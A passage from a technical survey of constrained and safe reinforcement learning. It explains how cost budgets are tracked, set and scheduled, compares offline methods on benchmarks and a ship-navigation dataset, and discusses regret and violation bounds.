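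The designer can round the costs to a coarser grid. Rounding up keeps the true total within the budget but may exclude jobs that would have fitted. Rounding down avoids this, but the true total may exceed the budget by up to one grid step per job, or 0.5 for 50 jobs and steps of 0.01. Sauté RL avoids the table by giving $z$ to a neural network as a continuous input, but training is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

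### A soft budget for limits on the average

A running budget can also enforce a limit on expected cost. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) builds on reachability analysis, a method from control theory that finds the states from which a controller can remain safe indefinitely. Most reachability methods deal with conditions that the controller must never break, such as staying out of a forbidden region, but Brahmanage and Kumar adapt the idea to a budget.

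Let $V_c^*(s)$ be the minimum future cost from state $s$, meaning the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from there. Let $Q_c^*(s,a)$ be the same quantity when the first action is $a$. With a remaining budget of $z$, the safe action set contains the actions the controller can still afford:

$$A(s,z)=\{a:\ Q_c^*(s,a)\le z\}.$$

This limit applies to each step and changes with the remaining budget. It does not depend on the reward, so a learner can estimate it before starting on the task.

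If nothing in the environment is random, the controller can use the same update as Sauté RL. A deterministic policy then meets the budget if and only if it always chooses from the safe action set. If transitions are random, tracking the remaining budget exactly can leave the controller without a safe action.

Suppose the budget is 1.5, there is no discounting, and an action has no immediate cost. It leads with equal probability to one of two states, whose minimum future costs are 0 and 2. The action's minimum expected cost is $0.5\times0+0.5\times2=1$, which is within the budget, so the action is in the safe set. Exact tracking leaves a budget of 1.5 in either state. That budget is more than enough in the first state but too small in the second, where every action has an expected cost of at least 2.

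Brahmanage and Kumar replace exact tracking with a soft update:

$$z'=V_c^*(s')+\frac{z-Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The first term is the minimum budget required in the next state. The second adds the surplus, the part of the current budget that the chosen action did not need. In the example, the surplus is $1.5-1=0.5$, so the new budget is 0.5 in the first state and 2.5 in the second. The controller still has a safe action in both states.

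The two new budgets average 1.5, the same amount that exact tracking leaves. The two methods always agree on average, because the average of $V_c^*(s')$ over the next states cancels against the future part of $Q_c^*(s,a)$. Brahmanage and Kumar use this to prove that if a policy always chooses from the safe set, its expected cost from any state where it has a budget of $z$ is at most $z$, provided that $z$ is at least the minimum future cost from that state. They apply the same idea at the start of a run, giving difficult starting states a larger share of the budget.

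The guarantee therefore applies to the average over runs. A run that reaches the second state has an expected cost of at least 2, and the rule allows up to 2.5, although the budget was 1.5. If the cost of 2 were certain, a controller with an almost-sure limit of 1.5 would have to avoid the action altogether.

The safe set can also exclude the best policy. At a budget of 1, it contains only the slow route, since the fast route has an expected cost of 4. The vehicle then earns a reward of 4 instead of the 5.5 it could average by driving fast in 25% of its runs. An operator could recover the difference by starting a quarter of the runs with a budget of 4 and the others with 0, but the method gives all runs from the same state the same budget. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their constraint may be stricter than the original when transitions are random. In a small grid world where they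 could compute the optimum, the loss of reward was small and shrank as movements became more predictable.

The soft update's formula gives it two weaknesses. First, it omits the measured cost. If a cost critic wrongly predicted zero cost everywhere, the budget would never fall, however many violations occurred, whereas exact tracking would register each one. Second, when there are several budgets, Brahmanage and Kumar propose keeping only the actions that are safe for every cost, but there may be none. Suppose there are only two actions, one with an energy cost of 1 and no collision cost, the other with a collision cost of 1 and no energy cost. If both budgets are 0.5, each action exceeds one of them, so no action is left.

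### Learning the soft budget from recorded data

Brahmanage and Kumar use offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and never controls the machine during training. Their method, BCRL, has three parts:

1. Two cost critics learn $V_c^*$ and $Q_c^*$ from the records, ignoring reward.
2. Each recorded transition receives a random budget, between $Q_c^*(s,a)$ and the largest possible total cost. The update rule then gives the budget for the next state.
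3. An ordinary offline algorithm learns to maximise reward, with the budget as part of the state.

Every recorded transition can be used for training, because any action is safe under a large enough budget. A dangerous manoeuvre appears in the training data only with a large budget.

Taking the minimum in $V_c^*$ can cause the underestimation of cost that Wu and colleagues found, and offline learning makes it worse because a critic can be badly wrong about actions that are not in the data. Implicit Q-learning, the algorithm used here, uses only recorded actions. It replaces the minimum with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to low values. An expectile parameter of 0.5 gives the ordinary mean, and lowering the parameter moves the estimate towards the lowest cost in the data.

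The final policy imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high advantage, but does not check whether an action is in the safe set. Brahmanage and Kumar found that it needs no extra penalty, because it stays close to its training data. However, their theorem assumes that the policy always chooses from the safe set and that the values of $V_c^*$ and $Q_c^*$ are exact, so it does not guarantee that the trained policy is safe.

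### Results on 38 offline tasks

Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with four other offline methods that can adapt to different budgets:

- CDT, the constrained decision transformer, predicts each action from the recent history and from two targets, the reward and the cost still to come.
- CAPS trains several policies and switches between them according to the remaining budget.
- CCAC trains a generative model of the recorded behaviour with the remaining budget as an input, and draws samples from it when training the policy.
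- LSPC first models the most cautious behaviour in the data. A second policy then seeks reward within the range of that model, so the budget has a less direct influence than in the other three.

The experiments used the 38 tasks of DSRL, a standard offline benchmark, with three budgets and three random seeds per task and 20 test runs for each combination. The table gives normalised reward, then cost as a multiple of the budget, so a cost above 1 is over budget.

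| Method | Safety Gym robots (21 tasks) | Bullet robots (8 tasks) | Simulated driving (9 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54; 1.06 ± 0.59 | 0.68; 1.04 ± 1.65 | 0.42; 0.80 ± 0.61 |
| CAPS | 0.36; 0.76 ± 1.43 | 0.57; 0.86 ± 1.82 | 0.38; 0.54 ± 0.69 |
| CCAC | 0.41; 3.18 ± 5.24 | 0.54; 1.07 ± 2.04 | −0.06; 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| LSPC | 0.34; 1.10 ± 1.75 | 0.60; 1.01 ± 1.35 | 0.74; 1.24 ± 0.89 |
| BCRL | 0.38; 0.57 ± 0.68 | 0.58; 0.67 ± 0.46 | 0.69; 0.81 ± 0.27 |

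BCRL was the only method whose average cost was within the budget on all 38 tasks. Among methods with an average cost below 1, it also had the highest average performance in all three groups. Brahmanage and Kumar claim this without the restriction on cost, but CDT earned more in both groups of robot tasks while going 4% to 6% over budget. CAPS was also within the budget in each group, and BCRL earned only 0.02 and 0.01 more reward than CAPS in the two groups of robot tasks, but 0.31 more in driving.

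Individual runs could exceed the budget even when the average cost was within it. On the task Point Button 1, BCRL's normalised cost was 0.79 ± 2.10. If the second figure is a standard deviation, at least one of the measured costs must have been more than six times the budget, because costs cannot be negative. Methods that stayed within the budget on average could also perform poorly on the task. On Car Button 2, all three of these methods had negative normalised reward.

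The main table uses the soft update for the robots and exact tracking for driving, where Brahmanage and Kumar treat the transitions as deterministic. In driving, average reward was 0.48 with the soft update and 0.69 with exact tracking. The two updates are identical in a deterministic task with exact critics, so this difference suggests that critic errors had a considerable effect, unless the driving tasks were less predictable than assumed. On the robots, the soft update gave higher reward and lower cost than exact tracking, although the differences in Safety Gym were small.

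Results also depended on the expectile parameter for cost. Changing it from 0.2 to 0.3 raised normalised cost from 0.07 to 3.09 on Ball Run, but lowered the cost from 1.19 to 0.80 on Hopper Velocity. A designer with only recorded data would have no simulator for finding out which setting was safe. When Brahmanage and Kumar stopped training the cost critic after 20%, 50% and 80% of the usual steps, they found only slightly more violations.

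Brahmanage and Kumar also compared BCRL with methods that need separate training for each budget. The simplest, which imitates only the safe recorded runs, came close to BCRL on the Safety Gym tasks, with a reward of 0.34 and a cost of 0.75. An offline method with a Lagrange multiplier had average costs of two to just over three times its budget in the three groups. BCRL trained within minutes, while the adaptive methods took two to three hours, though Brahmanage and Kumar call this comparison approximate.

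### Ships in the Singapore Strait

The other test used two years of ship-tracking data from the Singapore Strait, covering about 125,000 voyages by cargo ships and tankers. Captains cannot let an algorithm experiment in such a crowded waterway, so recorded data is the natural source. The controller earned a reward of 100 for reaching its destination and incurred a cost of 1 for each ten-second step within 555 metres of another vessel. Brahmanage and Kumar tested it in a simulator on the most congested fifth of the scenarios, with three seeds and 100 runs per seed.

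| Controller | Steps within 555 m of another ship | Runs that reached the destination | Average distance from the captain's track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% | 0 m |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 m |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 m |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 m |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 m |

Of the learned controllers, BCRL reached the destination most often but also had the most close encounters. CCAC's low rate of close encounters means little, because its ships never arrived and travelled at an unrealistic 21 metres per second, almost five times the captains' average. Choosing between BCRL and CAPS is harder, because CAPS's ships spent less time near others but failed to arrive in about a quarter of runs.

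The surrounding ships followed their recorded routes and did not react to the controlled vessel. A real captain might have given way or turned into the vessel's new path. Ships can also pass within 555 metres of each other without nearly colliding, so the rate measures crowding more than danger.

### Sequence models with a cost target

CDT trains a transformer network on recorded runs to predict each action from the recent history and the total reward and cost that followed until the end of the run. After training, the operator sets the desired totals, and the controller subtracts the reward and cost from each step as the run proceeds. The cost target then acts as the remaining budget, and the operator can change it without retraining.

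Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this can break the limit. The training objective treats both totals as targets to match, whereas the operator wants as much reward as possible and only a ceiling on cost. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the trained policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{target}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{target}\mid s)},$$

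where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the data. The formula favours actions that often preceded the target totals in the records, even if they sometimes preceded much worse ones.

In the two-route example, suppose half of the recorded runs used each route and the operator asks for a reward of 10 and a cost of 0. The fast route produced these totals in 60% of its runs, and the slow route never did. The model learns that every run with these totals took the fast route, so the policy always takes it. But whether the fast route produces these totals is a matter of chance, and the policy's expected cost is 4 although the target was 0.

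Setting the target to the best average result, a reward of 5.5 and a cost of 1, would not help either. Every recorded run has a reward of either 4 or 10 and a cost of either 0 or 10, so none matches this target. The formula is then undefined, and the network's output depends on how it generalises from other targets.

Bai and colleagues bound the gap between the requested totals and the expected results. For runs of $H$ steps, the bound grows with $(1/\alpha+2)H^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest probability, over starting states, that the recorded behaviour achieves the requested totals. If this probability falls from 10% to 1%, the factor in brackets rises from 12 to 102. Operators most want high reward at low cost, but runs that achieve this are often the rarest in the data, so the bound is often weakest for these requests.

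RCDT, the method Bai and colleagues propose, adds a penalty on estimated cost to the training objective and adjusts the penalty's weight automatically, as a Lagrangian method does. It also gives more weight to recorded runs with a good combination of reward and cost, and uses a learned value function to steer the policy towards higher reward. The operator can still set the cost target after training. Bai and colleagues report that a single trained policy achieves better trade-offs than earlier methods on the DSRL tasks across several budgets.

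## How the size of the budget is chosen

The methods described so far all take the budget as given. In the two-route example, the budget is 1 and an accident costs 10, so the operator accepts an accident in one run out of ten. If the designer had set the cost of an accident at 100 and left the budget at 1, the vehicle could take the fast route in only 2.5% of its runs, and the accepted accident rate would be 1%. A budget can be interpreted only once the designer has decided which events count as violations, how much each one costs, how long a run lasts and how heavily to discount later costs.

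### What counts as a violation

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole under three safety rules. The cart must stay within a stretch of track, its acceleration must stay below a limit, and the pole must not turn quickly when it is nearly upright. A parameter between 0 and 1 tightens or loosens each rule, and a budget of 25 violations is stricter when the rules are tighter. The researchers add that operators often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them.

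The right budget also depends on how often the controller acts. A robot that leans against a wall for one second commits 20 violations if it acts 20 times per second, but only 5 if it acts 5 times per second. If violations are weighted by type, with a weight of 1 for a scrape and 10 for an accident, the budget treats ten scrapes as equal to one accident. A designer who disagrees with that can give each kind of harm its own budget.

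### Discounted and undiscounted budgets

If a task sets the limit as a plain sum but the algorithm estimates a discounted cost, the designer has to convert one into the other, because, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes, the limit must be on the same scale as the cost it applies to. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a formula for the conversion. If the designer accepts violations at a share $q$ of the $N$ steps in a run, the discounted budget is

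$$d=q\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}\approx\frac{q}{1-\gamma}.$$

A limit of 25 violations in 1,000 steps means $q=0.025$, which gives a budget of about 2.5 at $\gamma=0.99$. A designer who entered 25 without converting it would permit 250 evenly spread violations over the same 1,000 steps.

The formula assumes that violations are spread evenly over the run. In the tests by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues they were not, because the cart broke its rules more often while it was swinging back and forth. A policy that violates the rule at every one of the last 500 steps has a discounted cost of only

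$$\sum_{t=500}^{999}0.99^t\approx0.65,$$

about a quarter of the budget, although it commits 500 violations. The budget of 2.5 would even permit violations at each of the last 633 steps. Yet a policy that violates the rule at the first three steps and never again has a discounted cost of 2.97 and fails.

No single discounted budget fixes this. To guarantee at most 25 violations whenever they occur, the budget would have to be about 0.0012, which is the discounted cost of 25 violations at the end of a run. That budget would allow a violation at the first step in only about one run in 800.

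A discount factor closer to 1 helps more. At $\gamma=0.999$, the policy with 500 late violations has a discounted cost of 239, well over the converted budget of 15.8. But the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in CPO's error bound is a hundred times larger at 0.999 than at 0.99. For runs of fixed length, the designer can discount rewards but not costs, as in the experiments with Sauté RL.

### Limits on the long-run average

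Some machines run with no natural end, and their operators care about the average number of violations per step over a long time. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, argue that a discounted limit encourages policies that are safe only in the short term. If the policy with late violations ran forever and violated the rule at every step from step 500 on, its discounted sum of violations would be 0.66, but its long-run average would be 1 violation per step, 40 times the intended 0.025.

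The mismatch arises because the states at the start of a run differ from those the policy visits in the long run. If runs began in states drawn from the policy's long-run distribution, the discounted cost would equal the average cost divided by $1-\gamma$, and the two limits would agree. The risk is greatest when a machine starts in good condition and later wears out or drifts into worse states.

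Agnihotri and colleagues also show that letting $\gamma$ approach 1 in CPO's theory does not solve the problem, because its error bound grows without limit. They derive a bound for average cost instead. Their bound replaces the discount factor with a number $\sigma^\star$ that measures how slowly the system forgets where it started:

$$\sigma^\star=\max_\pi\max_{i\ne1}\,(1-\lambda_{\pi,i})^{-1/2},$$

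where the $\lambda_{\pi,i}$ are the eigenvalues of the transition matrix under policy $\pi$, apart from the one that equals 1. If the largest of these is 0.99, $\sigma^\star$ is 10, and if it is 0.9999, $\sigma^\star$ is 100. The bound is therefore weak for systems that change slowly, which are also the ones where a discounted limit misses the most. They report that their algorithm outperformed CPO and several other methods on simulated robots, even when the others used a large discount factor.

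### Accepted harm, trade-off curves and convention

The most direct way to choose a budget is to start from a rate of harm that the operator accepts. If an insurer tolerates one accident in 100 trips instead of one in ten, the vehicle's budget falls from 1 to 0.1. When the accepted risk is a probability, Markov's inequality again turns it into an expected-cost budget. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) uses this approach and sets its discounted cost budget equal to the accepted risk. Its lemma requires a discount factor close enough to 1 and a short enough horizon, and the paper describes part of the argument as heuristic. For example, with $\gamma=0.99$, a discounted budget of 0.01 keeps the chance of a violation in ten steps below 1.1%, but it gives no guarantee over 500 steps.

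Often nobody can name an acceptable rate of violations in advance. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest examining the trade-off between reward and violations, which a budgeted policy can trace with one model, and choosing the level that works best. They consider this suitable where the limit is not absolute and a few more violations would allow a large improvement.

The curve is most useful if it bends. For the two routes, it is a straight line up to a budget of 4, so an operator who weighs reward against cost would choose either 0 or 4, as with a fixed weight on cost, and would find no reason on the curve to choose 1.

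Research papers usually take the budget from a benchmark. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a budget of 25 for four navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. Sharing a budget makes algorithms comparable, but the same budget can be tight in one task and loose in another. *SaFormer* (2023), which trains a sequence model on recorded runs, uses a budget of 4,300 across several tasks but raises it to 4,490 for one dataset because 4,300 is outside the range of the recorded data.

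### The lowest budget a policy can meet

No policy can meet a budget below the minimum achievable expected cost. For the two routes this minimum is 0, but if roadworks gave the slow route an expected cost of 0.5, no policy could meet a budget of 0.3. A Lagrangian method with a step size of 0.2 would then raise the multiplier by at least 0.04 every round, indefinitely, without reporting that the budget cannot be met. Reward would soon have almost no effect on the policy.

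A designer can estimate the minimum expected cost by training a policy on cost alone and measuring the result. The policy's true expected cost is at least the minimum, so the budget is feasible if that cost is within it. If the policy exceeds the budget, the budget may still be feasible, because training may have failed to find a better policy.

The measurement is also uncertain. If 1,000 runs pass without an accident, the true accident rate could still be about 0.3%. If each accident has a cost of 10, the expected cost would be 0.03 per run, so the test cannot confirm that a budget of 0.01 is feasible.

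Choosing a budget is harder when the policy is learned from recorded data. In one test, *SaFormer* set cost limits below the costs in its dataset. The trained model's average cost was 4,046 with a limit of 3,700, and 4,164 with a limit of 3,900. With a limit of 4,422, well within the data, the average cost was 4,381. The model may have exceeded the lower limits because no policy could do better, or only because the data contained no examples of a policy that did.

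Theoretical work usually assumes that the budget is achievable. Yu and colleagues assume that some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the budget (the Slater condition), and that the learner knows the margin but not the policy. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) assumes that the learner starts with a strictly safe policy and knows its expected cost. In practice, this policy could be an existing hand-written controller. Its measured cost gives the designer a budget known to be achievable, apart from measurement error.

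### Limits inferred from safety labels

Sometimes people can tell whether a run was safe but cannot write down the rule they applied. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) assumes that both the cost function and the budget are unknown. The learner is given only recorded runs or parts of runs, each labeled safe or unsafe.

Low and Kumar's simpler model estimates a cost $\hat c$ for every step and a budget $\hat b$. It predicts that a run is safe with probability $\sigma(\hat b-\sum_t\hat c_t)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. They point out that many combinations of costs and budget fit the labels equally well. For example, adding the same constant to the budget and to every run's total cost leaves every prediction unchanged.

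Limits on the average have a further ambiguity, because the labels show which runs exceed the limit but not by how much. Suppose every run with an accident is labeled unsafe. A budget of 1 then classifies all runs correctly whether the accident cost is estimated as 10 or 2. With an estimate of 2, the fast route has an expected cost of 0.8, which is within the budget, so the vehicle would always take it.

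The main method, TraCeS, limits the share of unsafe runs instead. It requires at least 90% of runs to be safe, which again gives a fast share of 25% for the two routes. A neural network estimates a factor between 0 and 1 for each step, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the run has been safe so far. A factor of 1 means the step did no harm. The network also summarises the run so far, and the policy receives this summary as an extra input, much as it receives the remaining budget in other methods.

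Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an ordinary Lagrangian method can enforce

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log \hat P_t\Big]\ge\log0.9 ,$$

where $\hat P_t$ is the factor for step $t$. Without discounting, this condition is stricter than the one it replaces. Suppose the model gives accident-free runs a 99% chance of being safe and runs with an accident a 1% chance. The vehicle could then take the fast route in only about 5% of its runs. The more certain the model is that a run was unsafe, the stricter the limit. Discounting works in the other direction and can hide late violations, so the practical version no longer guarantees the 90%.

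Low and Kumar tested the method on twelve simulated tasks with a true limit of 25 violations. The table lists reward and then cost for eight of these tasks, averaged over eight training runs. The second column shows the comparison method, a Lagrangian version of PPO that is given the true cost and budget.

| Task | Cost and budget known | Simpler model | TraCeS | Runs labelled for TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
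| Point Circle 1 | 46.6; 21.5 | 40.2; 25.3 | 43.2; 16.2 | 5,830 |
| Point Circle 2 | 41.7; 29.1 | 40.2; 22.7 | 41.1; 19.8 | 5,465 |
| Car Circle 1 | 18.3; 23.5 | 18.0; 28.2 | 17.4; 11.3 | 4,005 |
| Car Circle 2 | 16.2; 28.3 | 15.3; 44.0 | 15.2; 11.9 | 4,341 |
| Ant | 3,313; 14.4 | 3,097; 20.3 | 2,885; 19.5 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008; 2.1 | 2,624; 99.7 | 2,372; 22.4 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046; 29.1 | 1,620; 284.2 | 1,611; 17.1 | 2,993 |
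| Walker2d | 2,682; 10.3 | 2,491; 16.7 | 2,211; 24.1 | 5,735 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all twelve tasks, while the simpler model exceeded 25 on five of the eight shown. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, TraCeS earned about 20% less reward than the method that knows the limit, although Low and Kumar describe the two methods' rewards as close. The cost on Walker2d had a standard deviation of 3.9 across training runs, so some trained policies probably exceeded 25.

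The labels came from a script that applied the true limit without mistakes. Human judges would make errors, and few operators could get people to judge several thousand runs. Low and Kumar reduced the number of labels by requesting them mainly for runs where the model was uncertain. Labelling every run did not significantly change the results.

### Starting with a tight budget

The budget during training need not equal the budget for the finished policy. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start with a tight budget and gradually raise it to the target. They had observed smaller bursts of cost early in training with lower budgets, and suggest that the policy quickly learns to avoid extremely unsafe actions under a strict limit. Their method, Simmer, tracks the remaining budget as Sauté RL does and adjusts the starting budget.

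One version uses a proportional-integral (PI) controller. The designer writes a schedule of reference budgets, and after each round of training the controller compares the measured cost with the reference. The change in the budget is

$$u_k=K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{i\le k}e_i,\qquad e_k=d_k^{\mathrm{ref}}-\hat C_k ,$$

where $\hat C_k$ is the measured cost, the sum covers recent rounds, and a cap limits the size of each change. With gains of $K_P=0.01$ and $K_I=0.005$, a cost of 14 against a reference of 10 lowers the budget by 0.06 after the first round and, if nothing improves, by 0.08 after the second.

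The other version uses Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, to move between a few budget levels. When the cost is well above the current level, lowering the budget earns 2 points, and keeping or raising it loses 1. When the cost is well below the level, raising the budget earns 2 points. When the cost is near the level, keeping or raising the budget earns 1 point. The designer only has to list the levels, and the algorithm learns when to switch between them.

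On a pendulum task with a limit for every run, both versions had far fewer runs over budget during training than the same algorithm with a fixed budget. The PI version did better but needed a sensible schedule set in advance. Both still had a burst of violations at the start, which Sootla and colleagues consider unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment.

On the pendulum task, adding the remaining budget to the state almost eliminated violations of the mean limit, which made the two schedulers unnecessary. On six Safety Gym tasks, a schedule raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. With a PID multiplier, this schedule gave about the same returns as a fixed budget and generally lower costs during training. It needed more data because the algorithm in effect learns a series of policies. The method also assumes that the task is solvable at every budget in the schedule,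 so the starting budget cannot be below the minimum achievable cost.

### Starting with a loose budget

A strict limit can also stop a policy from finding good behaviour. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of a robot that avoids obstacles so carefully from the start that it settles on a long detour. If it ignored the obstacles at first, it could find the direct path and then learn to pass them safely.

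The algorithm adds a term to CPO's prediction of the next policy's cost. The term is negative when an update makes the policy less likely to take actions that lead to states where the run is already over budget, and positive when the update makes such actions more likely. A negative term loosens the limit, so a policy that is becoming safer can continue to seek reward while it is still over the limit. The size of the term is proportional to $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ starts near 1 and falls during training. This factor is 9 at $\alpha=0.9$, 1 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.11 at $\alpha=0.1$.

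In a task where a drone flies in a circle, early returns and costs were close to those of an unconstrained method, and the cost then fell gradually to the limit. The extra budget at the start was much larger than the limit. In a task where a robot car pushes a box, the extra budget raised the return considerably, but costs were slightly higher than with CPO. Across the four tasks, the final policies met the limit or came very close to it. One task's limit was near the unconstrained cost, so that task tested whether the method avoided needless caution rather than whether it enforced a tight budget.

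Ma and colleagues also start with a large budget, but let the results of training determine how it changes. Their method alternates between two stages:

1. It maximises reward within the current cost budget and records the reward achieved.
2. It minimises cost while keeping reward at or above that level. The cost achieved becomes the next budget.

If the cost is still above the desired budget when these stages converge, a projection step moves the policy to the nearest one with a lower cost, and the two stages start again. In the two-route example, with an initial budget of 4, the first stage finds the fast route and a reward of 10. The second stage cannot reduce the cost without losing reward, so the budget would stay at 4 without a projection. A projection that closes half the gap to the desired budget of 1 lowers it to 2.5, the next one to 1.75, and so on. Alternating between the two stages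 helps only while the policy can improve on reward or cost without getting worse on the other.

The table compares the method with CPO and with interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), the barrier method that Ma and colleagues use within each stage. Each entry gives the reward and then the cost for a budget of 25.

| Task | Adaptive budget | IPO, fixed budget | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 26.5; 26.9 | 25.5; 27.5 | 19.8; 27.7 |
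| Car Circle | 14.0; 24.3 | 13.9; 26.8 | 13.8; 35.1 |
| Point Goal | 22.4; 26.7 | 20.8; 27.9 | 17.2; 26.4 |
| Point Circle | 27.1; 1.1 | 31.5; 6.2 | 32.7; 12.9 |

The adaptive method exceeded the budget in two tasks. In Point Circle, it used little of the budget and earned the least reward of the three. Ma and colleagues rate a cost as better the closer it is to 25, whether above or below. By that measure, their cost of 26.9 in Car Goal is better than a Lagrangian method's 21.0, but an operator with a firm limit would prefer the Lagrangian method because it stayed within the limit.

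The evidence is stronger for a simulated four-legged robot with a budget of 2 for each of several costs, where all the methods stayed within their limits. The adaptive method reached a normalised reward of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for IPO with a fixed budget. IPO with a preset schedule from loose to tight reached 0.86, so simply starting with a looser budget added almost nothing. Under that schedule, the reward rose early and then dropped as the budget tightened.

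### Exploration against early violations

Whether to start with a tight or loose budget depends mainly on where training takes place. If the two-route vehicle trained for 1,000 runs with a budget of 4 instead of 1, it could take the fast route every time, with about 400 accidents instead of 100. The extra 300 accidents would rule the method out on a real road. In a simulator they do no harm, and even a small improvement in the final policy may justify them, so Ma and colleagues require only the final policy to meet the limit.

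Starting with a very tight budget also has a drawback. With a budget of 0, the vehicle would never take the fast route, so it would not learn how often accidents happen there. When the budget later rose, the vehicle would have to explore that route without any estimate of its risk. Simmer postpones this exploration until the policy has learned to avoid the worst actions elsewhere, but it cannot make the exploration unnecessary. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues compared their methods with Simmer, so it remains unclear how much final reward a designer gives up by starting with a tight budget.

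## Guarantees during learning, from finite to continuous state spaces

A theorem can bound the number of violations in every task that satisfies its assumptions, whereas experiments can only count them in a few simulated tasks. For problems with finitely many states, some algorithms provably keep every policy within the budget from the first run. Similar theorems for continuous states rely on assumptions that many robots do not meet.

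### Regret and two totals of violation

Suppose a learner completes $K$ runs and follows policy $\pi_k$ in run $k$. Its regret is the expected reward it gives up compared with $\pi^*$, the best policy within the budget:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)\big).$$

Two totals measure overspending:

$$V_{\pm}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big),\qquad V_{+}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k)-d\big]_+ .$$

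The signed violation $V_\pm$ lets a cautious run offset a reckless one. The positive-part violation $V_+$ counts only the runs whose policy is over budget. With the two routes and a budget of 1, one run of always driving fast followed by three of always driving slowly gives these totals:

| Run | Policy | Expected cost | Regret | Signed violation | Positive-part violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
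| 1 | Always fast | 4 | −4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Always slow | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Always slow | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Always slow | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The simple Lagrangian method settled into this cycle. If it repeats for 1,000 runs, the regret and the signed violation are still 0, but the positive-part violation is 750. Regret can cancel in the same way, because a policy that exceeds the budget can earn more reward than the best policy that stays within it.

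Most theorems show that a total grows more slowly than $K$, so its average per run shrinks towards zero. If the total grows like $\sqrt K$, halving the average takes four times as many runs. A bound on the positive-part violation $V_+(K)$ also limits the number of runs whose policy is over budget by $x$ or more, which is at most $V_+(K)/x$.

Both totals use the expected cost of each policy, so a vehicle that takes the fast route with probability 0.25 in every run has zero violation by either measure, even though it has accidents.

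### Optimistic learning in finite problems

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta analysed both totals in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Their algorithm OptCMDP keeps a confidence interval for every reward, cost and transition probability. In each run, it uses linear programming to find the best policy for the most favourable problem that fits the intervals, then follows that policy. Regret and positive-part violation both grow like $\sqrt K$, and the only safety assumption is that some policy can meet the budget.

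This optimism extends to cost, so early violations are expected by design. A vehicle that has never tried the fast route would plan as if that route had no accidents, and would take it every time. With 95% confidence intervals and a typical accident record, it would need about 17 fast trips, with about seven accidents, to show that always driving fast exceeds the budget.

Efroni and colleagues also analysed two Lagrangian algorithms, which need less computation. They could bound only the signed violation for these algorithms, and left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

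*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can. Like Rozada and colleagues, Müller and colleagues add terms to the Lagrangian that damp oscillations. One term rewards randomness in the policy, and the other is proportional to the sum of the squared multipliers. They combine these terms with optimistic estimates of the unknown problem. With high probability, the positive parts of both regret and violation grow no faster than $K^{0.93}$.

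That rate is very slow. The settings in the theorem imply an exponent of 13/14, so halving the bound on the average violation takes about 16,000 ($2^{14}$) times as many runs. Even if the constant in the bound were 1, the bound would allow a violation of 0.1 in every run until $K$ exceeded $10^{14}$. Müller and colleagues believe that a better analysis could tighten the bound.

Müller and colleagues ran simulations on random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per run. They chose rewards and constraints that conflict, because randomly drawn ones rarely do. The ordinary Lagrangian method kept breaking the limit however long it ran, and changing its learning rate affected how often it swung but not how far. The regularised method settled down. However, the ordinary method had better signed totals, so an evaluation that allowed cancellation would have favoured the less safe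 algorithm. The researchers chose the settings by experiment, because the theorem's settings would have needed many more runs to show a benefit.

### Why zero violation needs a safe start

Without prior knowledge of the problem, no algorithm can guarantee staying within the budget from the first run. Suppose the vehicle is at a fork between the fast route and the slow one, with no information about which is which. If its first policy goes left with probability $q$, its expected cost is $4q$ when the left road is the fast one and $4(1-q)$ when the right one is. To meet a budget of 1 in both cases, $q$ would have to be both at most 0.25 and at least 0.75.

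In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), Liu and colleagues give the learner a safe policy and its expected cost, which must be strictly below the budget. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, estimates rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically. It considers only policies whose pessimistic cost is within the budget, and uses the safe policy while its estimates are too uncertain. With high probability, no policy it runs exceeds the budget, and regret over $K$ episodes still grows like $\sqrt K$.

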